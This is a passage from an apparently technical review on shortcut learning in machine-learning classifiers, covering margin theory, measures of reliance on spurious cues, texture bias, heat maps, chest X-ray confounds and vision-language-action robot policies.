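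This classifier gets every clean drawing right because shape always has the larger weight, but it can fail when shape is faint. For example, it misclassifies a smudged star with 40% of the usual shape signal, in a corner where moons used to be, at t = 10, when shape contributes 0.81 and position −0.92. By t = 100 the contributions are 1.65 and −1.08, and it classifies the star correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this source of error statistical skew, and they isolated it in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. Then they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication does not move the boundary that best separates the classes, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set,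 both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

### Large margins and the cost of exceptions

If training continued forever, the position weight in the example would become negligible. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-feature task, that solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which does not use position. Real classifiers still use spurious cues after very long training, so the example must be missing something.

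Nagarajan and colleagues found part of the explanation by measuring how large the weights must be to separate real images by the intended features alone. These weights grow with the number of training images, presumably because a larger set contains more difficult cases. Fitting only the few images that the cue would misclassify therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set. A classifier can use the cue for most of the data and the intended features for these exceptions, and have smaller weights overall than one that uses the intended features throughout. They call this difference in weight size geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for the whole set. For a cue coded as ±1, they prove that the max-margin weight on the cue lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and reversing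 the cue turns a margin of 1 into −0.6 or worse. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

Puli and colleagues, in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that a max-margin classifier can fit the exceptions to a spurious cue by memorising irrelevant detail instead of using the intended feature. In a made-up set of ten drawings, for example, shape has the value +1 or −1 and is always right. Position has the value +10 or −10 and is right in every drawing except the tenth, a star. The star also has a blemish with the value 20 that no other drawing has.

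- With shape alone, a weight of 1 gives every drawing a margin of 1. The sum of squares is 1.
- With position alone, a weight of 0.1 gives nine drawings a margin of 1 and the tenth a margin of −1. A weight of 0.1 on the blemish adds 2 and brings the tenth up to 1. The sum of squares is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

The best mixture of the two gets 0.98 of each ordinary drawing's margin from position and 0.02 from shape. It classifies every training drawing correctly. A new star in a moon's corner has no such blemish, so the classifier labels it a moon. Real pictures rarely contain one conspicuous blemish, but hundreds of small irrelevant details can together have the same effect.

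Puli and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 examples and 300 features. One feature determined the label, another was a spurious cue that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large as the first, and the other 298 were noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about one billionth and training accuracy was 100%. Accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the cue was right only 10% of the time. Simplicity in the sense of Shah and colleagues cannot explain this result, because both informative features were linear. Excess capacity cannot explain it either, because the classifier had fewer parameters than examples. The factor of ten matters a great deal, because the theorem behind the experiment requires a cue that is large in scale and has few exceptions. The theorem therefore does not imply that cross-entropy training picks up every spurious cue.

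Margins may also explain the star and moon network's choice between position and size. Suppose that a star has 200 white pixels and a moon 150. The unit described earlier, which adds the pixels in two quarters of the picture and subtracts those in the other two, outputs +200 for a star and −150 for a moon. A unit that adds all the pixels and compares the total with 175 outputs +25 and −25. With pixel weights of the same size, position separates the classes by a much wider margin. (The network had three layers, so this is a plausible account and no more.)

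A classifier that uses only a perfectly reliable feature can give every example the same margin, while one that relies on a spurious cue gives smaller margins to the examples where the cue fails. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four losses that penalise margins beyond a certain size. With no information about the cue, these losses raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7%. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the spurious cue, they raised it from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7%.

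Spectral decoupling, one of the four losses, also works on the linear task, where an assumption behind the gradient starvation proof fails, so a remedy can evidently work for reasons other than the one that motivated it.

### Availability and predictivity

The factor of ten is one case of a more general effect. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built synthetic data to vary the two separately, and they object that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes them. Earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen had already shown that, given two equally predictive image features, networks mostly came to represent the one that a linear formula could more easily read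 out from the untrained network.

In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its size. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of shapes, colours and textures, then tested it on new combinations in which the two features pointed to different classes. The network mostly classified by whichever feature covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed its preference. With size and noise held equal, they found no strong preference for shape, colour or texture.

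In a well-known test, each image combines the outline of one object with the texture of another. A standard network classified these images by outline 21% of the time. But the texture fills the whole frame, while the outline occupies only part of it. When researchers re-examined the test and masked the texture outside the outline, the same network classified images by outline 66% of the time.

Availability is harder to measure when a network can use several cues. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures it with the neural tangent kernel, the same linear approximation that underlies the starvation proof. A cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label, so the measure does not fully separate availability from predictivity. On Waterbirds, the measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned late, after a faster one.

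### When imbalance helps

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a task where a network does better the fewer exceptions it sees, the reverse of what all these accounts suggest. They gave small transformers sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the spurious cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the cue agreed with the label in training, and tested the networks on sequences where it never did. They ran each configuration 30 times and counted a run as a success if it reached 100% on that test at any checkpoint.

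| Cue right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |
| 70% | 2 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| 90% | 0 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

Chou and Hoang attribute this to shortcut saturation. When the cue is right for 90% of examples, the network soon classifies those examples confidently and their gradients shrink. The exceptions, which the network gets wrong, then dominate training. At the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times as large as that from the other examples in one-layer, one-head networks, and about 17 times as large in two-layer, two-head networks. In the two-layer networks, the gradient from the exceptions seems to have reorganised the attention heads around the true rule.

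The gradient fades here as it does in gradient starvation, but the outcome is the opposite. The difference probably comes from how each model handles the exceptions. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier could use noise to memorise them, whereas these transformers often found the rule that covered them.

These results do not show that imbalanced data help large networks in general. At a cue rate of 50%, the cue carried no information and so offered no shortcut, yet the two-layer networks still failed. They seem to have had difficulty learning odd and even sums at all, and to have used the cue as an intermediate step when it was informative. An easier version of the task supports this reading. With numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in every run on balanced data. The successes on imbalanced data were also fragile. When the researchers penalised large weights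 more heavily, 21 of 30 runs reached 100% at a cue rate of 90%, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance. On one of the four tasks in the study, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network.

Randomness in training also affects which cue a classifier learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* assumes that separate parts of the network handle the shortcut and the intended feature. It then derives that computing each training step from the full training set favors the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favors the intended feature. In its experiments with colored digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on color, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

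### Classifiers that model the whole input

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative. They estimate P(Y | X) directly and can stop learning once one cue is enough to predict the label. A generative classifier learns P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and then applies Bayes' theorem. It has to model both the bird and the water because both are in the picture.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from modern generators. For images they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise, had the model remove it once under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text they used a language model that predicts the words of a comment given its label. They trained everything from scratch and gave no method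 any information about the cues.

| Benchmark (and what the test measures) | ERM | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon, tissue slides (new hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW, satellite images (worst region, later years) | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (worst group) | 53.3% | 61.4% |

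The generative classifiers also beat three methods designed to counter spurious cues on all five benchmarks, though on CelebA the lead over the best of them was half a percentage point. On CivilComments the gain had a price, since accuracy on the original distribution fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. (ERM's score on Waterbirds is much lower than in Puli and colleagues' experiments, probably because these networks started from random weights.)

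Li and colleagues checked the explanation by tracking gradients on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradient from the majority of comments soon vanished, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative model, the gradients from both the majority and the minority persisted. When they trained the same language model to predict the words and then the label, its worst-group accuracy did not improve. The benefit therefore came from classifying by how well each label accounts for the text, not just from learning to generate text.

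Generative classifiers have an inductive bias towards features that vary little within a class. Li and colleagues showed this with simulated data containing an intended feature, a cue that was right 90% of the time, and noise. When the intended feature determined the label, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the cue after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, so that by itself it would be right only about 95% of the time, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both the original and the shifted distribution. Diffusion-based generative classifiers are also very slow, because they have to run the model many times for every label.

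### What corrections need to know

The most direct correction is to rebalance the groups, which are combinations of label and cue, such as blond men. Options include discarding pictures from the large groups, giving the small groups more weight, or using Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the CelebA comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, Group DRO reached 87.8% accuracy in the worst group, against 83.2% for spectral decoupling. However, Group DRO requires a gender label for every training picture.

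The method of rebalancing also matters. Puli and colleagues note that weighting the small groups more heavily leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, for the same reason that duplicating pictures does. Discarding pictures can change the solution, but the smaller training set is easier to memorise.

Some methods are presented as needing no group labels for training, but use them to choose settings such as the learning rate. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data, its accuracy in CelebA's worst group was 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training (ERM). With settings chosen without group labels, Just Train Twice fell to 53.3% and ERM to 57.5%. Choosing settings with group labels therefore raised ERM's accuracy by about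 15 points, far more than the 2.4 points gained by switching from ERM to Just Train Twice with those labels available.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections under conditions closer to those in medicine, with little data and very few exceptions. Methods based on explanations of individual decisions generally did better than Group DRO and than retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had earlier helped develop, was the most consistent. It adds altered versions of the training pictures and was the only one of the five that needed no group labels. An automatic tool that groups pictures by which regions influenced the decision was poor at supplying those labels when the cue was complex or the exceptions were rare.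 Validation sets contained so few exceptions that choosing settings became unreliable.

Editing pictures avoids the need for group labels but requires knowing what to edit, and Alavi shows how editing only some of the spurious cues can cause new errors. Suppose the logistic example at the start of this section had a third cue, a background that is right 90% of the time, with a weight of 2.20. For a picture whose position is misleading but whose shape and background are right, the score is 2.94 − 3.89 + 2.20 = 1.25, and the classifier is correct. If the backgrounds are randomised in training, their weight drops to zero. The score becomes −0.95 and the classifier is wrong, because the background no longer compensates for the misleading position. The worst case still improves, from −3.15 when position and background both mislead to −0.95, but the classifier gets it right only if position is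 edited too.

The edits must also leave the object unchanged. If shape predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and one unedited cue does so 90% of the time, then by Alavi's formula at most 5.6% of the accepted edits may change the object without changing its label. When the training data were noiseless, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero. Alavi's procedure, which proposes edits based on the classifier's mistakes, beat group-label methods on two benchmarks when it had a ready-made library of the right edits. With edits from a generative model, it beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

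Every method needs some outside knowledge, because two different causal processes can produce the same training distribution and differ in which feature will keep predicting the label. Group labels and lists of permitted edits give some information about which process produced the data. Generative classifiers and penalties on large margins instead rely on the assumption that the intended feature is the one most consistently tied to the label, which is false for the coloured digits.

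## How reliance on a cue is measured, and what has been found

A classifier relies on a cue if changing only that cue in the input changes the classifier's output. For the stars and moons, let f(s, p) be the classifier's answer to a drawing with shape s in position p. The classifier relies on position if f(s, p) differs from f(s, p′) for some shape and some pair of positions. The share of drawings in which the answer changes is one measure of how much the classifier relies on position. In causal terms, the experimenter intervenes on position and observes the trained classifier's output.

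Reliance on a cue is easily confused with two weaker facts, that the cue correlates with the label in the data and that researchers can read it from a network's features. Either can be true when the classifier's answers do not depend on the cue. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes both from reliance. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a network on chest X-rays from two sources. A linear formula could then identify an X-ray's source from the network's features with 98.9% accuracy. A change to the training reduced this to 85.0%, where guessing would give 50%, but did not reliably improve diagnosis on X-rays from a third source. Either the diagnoses had depended little on the source, or the features still contained enough information about the source for the network to use.

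In practice, nobody can change one property of a photograph and nothing else. Pasting an object onto a new background leaves seams, and smoothing away texture also softens outlines. The tests also alter the cue in different ways, so they can disagree about the same classifier even if each one changes only the cue. The logistic classifier from the previous section, with weights of 3.89 for position and 2.94 for shape, is an example. Removing a cue from its input means setting that cue's value to 0.

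| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse position, keep shape | The answer changes in every picture |
| Reverse shape, keep position | The answer never changes |
| Remove position | Accuracy falls from 98% to 95% |
| Remove shape | Accuracy stays at 98% |

The classifier always follows position when the two cues conflict, but its accuracy hardly changes when either cue is missing. The first result suggests total reliance on position, and the second suggests reliance on neither cue. Both results are correct, because the classifier follows position whenever it is present and uses shape when position is absent. A suppression test therefore underestimates reliance on a cue that has a good substitute. A conflict test can miss a cue that is always overridden, even if that cue strongly affects confidence, as shape does here: reversing it changes the classifier's score by 5.88.

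### Animals in unfamiliar places

The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which shows three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial service gave them. The service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a photograph taken in an alpine pasture. For one beach photograph, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another they included "mammal" but not "cow". The photographs illustrate the problem but do not measure how often it occurs.

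Beery and colleagues measured reliance on the background using camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's background hardly changes, and each location has its own mix of species, so the background helps to predict the animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest to distinguish 15 kinds of animal. It misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations.

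They then repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to the animal. The error rates were 8.14% at the old locations and 19.56% at the new ones. Removing most of the background halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The crops contained some background, and the locations also differed in lighting and camera type. Because many things change at once, a test at new locations can show that a classifier fails there, but not which change is responsible.

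### Swapping the background

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) started with images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gradually changed only the background.

1. They cut the object out of each photograph and filled the hole, which gave them 1,137 backgrounds without their objects.
2. They measured how far apart any two classes are for existing classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each class, and the distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. They averaged this over ten classifiers.
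3. They pasted new objects into each background, from classes close to that of the original object and from classes far from it.

Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models tested, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant. CLIP showed the same decline. Pasting cannot easily explain the result, because the images at both ends of the scale were composites and the decline remained when the researchers controlled for the object's size, its placement and visible seams.

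Six representative models also identified the object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Their accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than in the original photographs. The models therefore relied mainly on the objects themselves and partly on the surroundings.

For a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose rather than fell with distance. The decline also appeared only when Bersch and colleagues took distances from image classifiers. The curves had different shapes when they measured distance by the relations between words in a dictionary-like database, or by CLIP's representation of the class names. "Semantic distance" in this study therefore partly reflects which classes a classifier treats as similar.

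Models that answer questions about pictures can wrongly identify an object as present when its usual surroundings are shown. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one model made this error on 61.2% of pictures that showed only the object's usual background, and on 64.8% of photographs from which an editing tool had removed the object. Further training against such associations reduced the rates to between 12% and 23%. The model appears to be LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 may make this error much less often.

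### The dispute over texture

In the best-known conflict test, mentioned in the previous section, each image has the outline of one object and the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so the unfamiliar style might have caused the poor results. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 hybrids such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories.

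The shape share is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for the convolutional network ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for the older AlexNet. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. This raised its shape share to 81% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. So a convolutional network can learn to classify by shape when texture is uninformative in the training data.

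In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised two objections to the hybrids besides the one that texture fills the whole frame. The repainted textures also contained pieces of outline and colour. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own test suppresses one cue at a time. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall outline, then did the same to the original with a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives accuracy under each change as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

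| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training greatly reduces this reliance in ResNet-50, though evidently not in every architecture. CLIP's results are close to those of people. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture.

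The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks in the table, because the changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges wherever two pieces meet. And as the two-cue example shows, a network that can use shape will do well without texture, even if it relies more on texture when both are present. The comparison between the two grids is more informative. A basic ResNet-50 classifies images fairly well when the shuffled pieces are about 75 pixels wide and badly when they are about 37 pixels wide, so it seems to need fairly large parts of an object but not their arrangement.

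Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how both studies measure bias. Many of the original hybrids are hard to recognise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. The shape share also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue, since 8% right on shape and 2% on texture gives the same share as 80% and 20%. And the test allows answers from only 16 categories. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the hybrids and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither.

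Their replacement shows each cue separately. It has ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. The score for a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class in the network's full list of answers, so a correct class in second place scores 1/2. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, which means no preference for texture, compared with 0.77 on the older hybrids.

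One weakness of this test is that a picture with only one cue shows whether a network can use that cue, but not which cue it would follow when both are present. Kim and colleagues also chose classes with one dominant cue, and they judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from various training methods.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues measured the use of overall shape without setting it against texture. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

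Scores varied widely across the 86 models. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.61%, while one of the same size that learned from captions scored 77.78%, though their ImageNet accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. Training on repainted photographs greatly raised the shape share but had little or no effect on this score. Apparently, the shape share can rise because a network has become worse at using texture, without getting better at using shape.

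The papers' results conflict less than their titles do. A standard ResNet-50 follows texture when the texture of another class fills the picture, but it still recognises most ordinary photographs after their texture is smoothed. The original claim that such networks make little use of an object's overall outline has held up well, but the claim that they are inherently biased towards texture has not, because the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the images, the training and the measure.

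### Heat maps

Researchers can only change a cue they already suspect. Heat maps are meant to reveal cues nobody has thought of. They give each pixel in a picture an importance score, often based on how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, and show the scores as colours. In a famous case, a heat map for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark that was common in the horse pictures.

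In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether heat maps highlight a watermark because the classifier uses it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the animal. The third had no watermarks.

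They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The network trained with the predictive watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer went with the class. The network trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both. Changing the test data made it easy to tell which network had learned the shortcut.

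The heat maps differed little between networks trained with an informative watermark and those trained with an uninformative one. Clark and colleagues applied five popular heat-map methods and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever network they examined. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks. A simple edge detector, which uses no information from any network, also highlighted it.

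Brightness was part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the encoding to give dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones, the networks performed as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. Some heat map methods multiply a pixel's influence by its value, which would explain this.

A network trained with the uninformative watermark may have learned to subtract it from the picture to identify the animal underneath. The watermark's pixels would then affect the calculation even though the watermark does not favour either label, so a heat map that highlights them would not be strictly wrong. However, a user still cannot tell from the heat map whether the network has learned a shortcut.

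Another way to find unsuspected cues is to look for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier's answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed pixels step by step from the small photographs of a benchmark called CIFAR-10, always taking those whose loss least affected the network's confidence. With 95% of the pixels gone, the networks classified the pictures about as accurately as before and slightly more confidently, although people could make nothing of the remaining dots. New networks trained only on such dots also classified test pictures well, so the dots contained real information about the labels. (Some of it may lie in the choice of dots, which depended on the original network's answer.)

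A set of pixels can be enough for a network to classify an image without being what the network relies on. One network was 94.8% accurate on its own selection of pixels, but a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate on the same selection. Evidently many small sets of pixels are sufficient, and finding one does not show how the network uses the remaining pixels when given the whole image.

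### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sites combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. When the two sites were scored separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

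The combined figure can be higher than both of its parts because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. The token was not essential, since on average 36 of 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. (Whether the hospital counts as a spurious cue is a separate question, as its patients may really have had more pneumonia.)

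This evidence doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
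|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better at the two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but it did worse in Indiana than the network trained on balanced data. In the first row, a rule based only on the hospital would have an AUC of about 0.76. These results are strong evidence that the network relied on the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia.

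Chest drains offer a similar cue for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a drain, so a classifier that detects drains can do well on patients who no longer need a diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. They trained a linear classifier on features from MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, and got AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

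A gap of 0.03 instead of 0.17 is poor evidence of progress. The newer classifier did better than the old one on patients without drains but much worse on patients with them. A computer had labelled the drains in the patients without pneumothorax, and of five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined from the two datasets, three contained a drain but were labelled as having none. Such errors blur the difference between the groups. The comparison is also between different patients, who may differ in more than the drain, rather than between two versions of the same X-ray.

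### Robots that follow the scene

The largest failures in the recent literature are in robot control. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm. It is not strictly a classifier, but it has to determine which task to perform, and it can do this from the scene alone if the scene indicates the task. *LangForce* (2026) compared a model trained without instructions with one trained with them. Across 24 simulated tasks, the model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the model trained with them succeeded 47.8% of the time.

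How much a robot policy needs its instructions depends on the benchmark. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, unreadable instructions on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. The policy succeeded every time on the tasks that differ in their objects, and 82% to 86% of the time on those that differ in layout. On tasks that share one scene and differ only in the goal, it succeeded 10% of the time. A high score on the first two groups is therefore no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

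*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies follow the instruction or a visual cue. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera angle. In testing, each instruction was paired with the other task's angle. Two widely used policies, π0 and π0.5, went for the object that matched the camera angle in 99% and 100% of these crossed trials and never completed the instructed task. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, never went for the object that matched the angle, but it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. Its failures had other causes, so a low success rate alone would not have shown reliance on the cue.

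In the training data behind these figures, the angle identified the task perfectly, so both cues fitted the data equally well, as with the stars and moons. The results also depended on which cues were used. On a real robot, SmolVLA ignored a cup's colour that had been paired with the task in training. When a towel in the background was also paired with the task, the model followed the visual cues in 27.5% of crossed trials.

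Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by training the visual part of each model to make a second network worse at predicting the task from its features. For π0, the rate of following the cue fell from 99% to 0%, and success on crossed trials rose from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, the method failed in one of three training runs. A linear formula could still predict the task from the visual features afterwards, so the models still contained the information but had stopped relying on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which researchers can predict the instructed target from a policy's features but the policy fails to act on it.

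Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six policies almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

That result doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction had led the arm to the old place. To find out, the researchers kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and a third policy moved the arm to where the scene's original task would have taken it, so they were relying on the scene. π0, a variant of π0, and usually π0.5 moved the arm to where the newly requested object had been in training, so they were using the instruction, but only to select a location from training.

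π0.5 also shows the limits of looking inside a network. When the object moved, the attention from its name in the instruction followed it, reaching 6.4 times the average for the image. Yet by a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 attempts, so a map of this attention would have wrongly suggested that the arm would usually reach for the object. Zhang and colleagues tested what the arm depended on by blocking the routes through which the instruction can influence the movement. The count fell to 0 when they blocked the route through the image and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movement.

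With every object in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes led to the same spot, so blocking one could not show which the policy would follow if they disagreed. The researchers then strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, without retraining the policy. On a larger set of tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the right object in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%.

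## When a correlation counts as spurious

A test of reliance can show that a classifier uses a cue, but not that it should have used something else. The pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, and pneumonia was in fact far more common among one hospital's patients. Researchers use "spurious" in several senses, and whether the hospital is a spurious cue depends on which one is meant.

### The statistical definition

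In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other. It can arise by chance in a small sample, or because a third variable influences both. Suppes, in *Problems of Causal Analysis in the Social Sciences*, says that when a third variable is responsible, the correlation usually vanishes once that variable is held constant. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide, quotes the statistician Karl Pearson's related observation that mixing unlike groups can create a correlation that none of the groups has by itself. The metal token on the chest X-rays is an example. Within one hospital the token looks much the same for every patient, so it cannot separate the sick from the healthy there, but it can when X-rays from two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia are combined.

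Machine learning researchers still use the definition. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, treats an association as spurious if it does not reflect a true arrow in the causal graph. But the definition is a poor guide to which cues a classifier should use.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. It is also about as stable as the moon's orbit, and a model could predict the tides reasonably well from the light. (The relation is not a straight line. The tidal range is greatest at full moon and at new moon, when the nights are brightest and darkest.)

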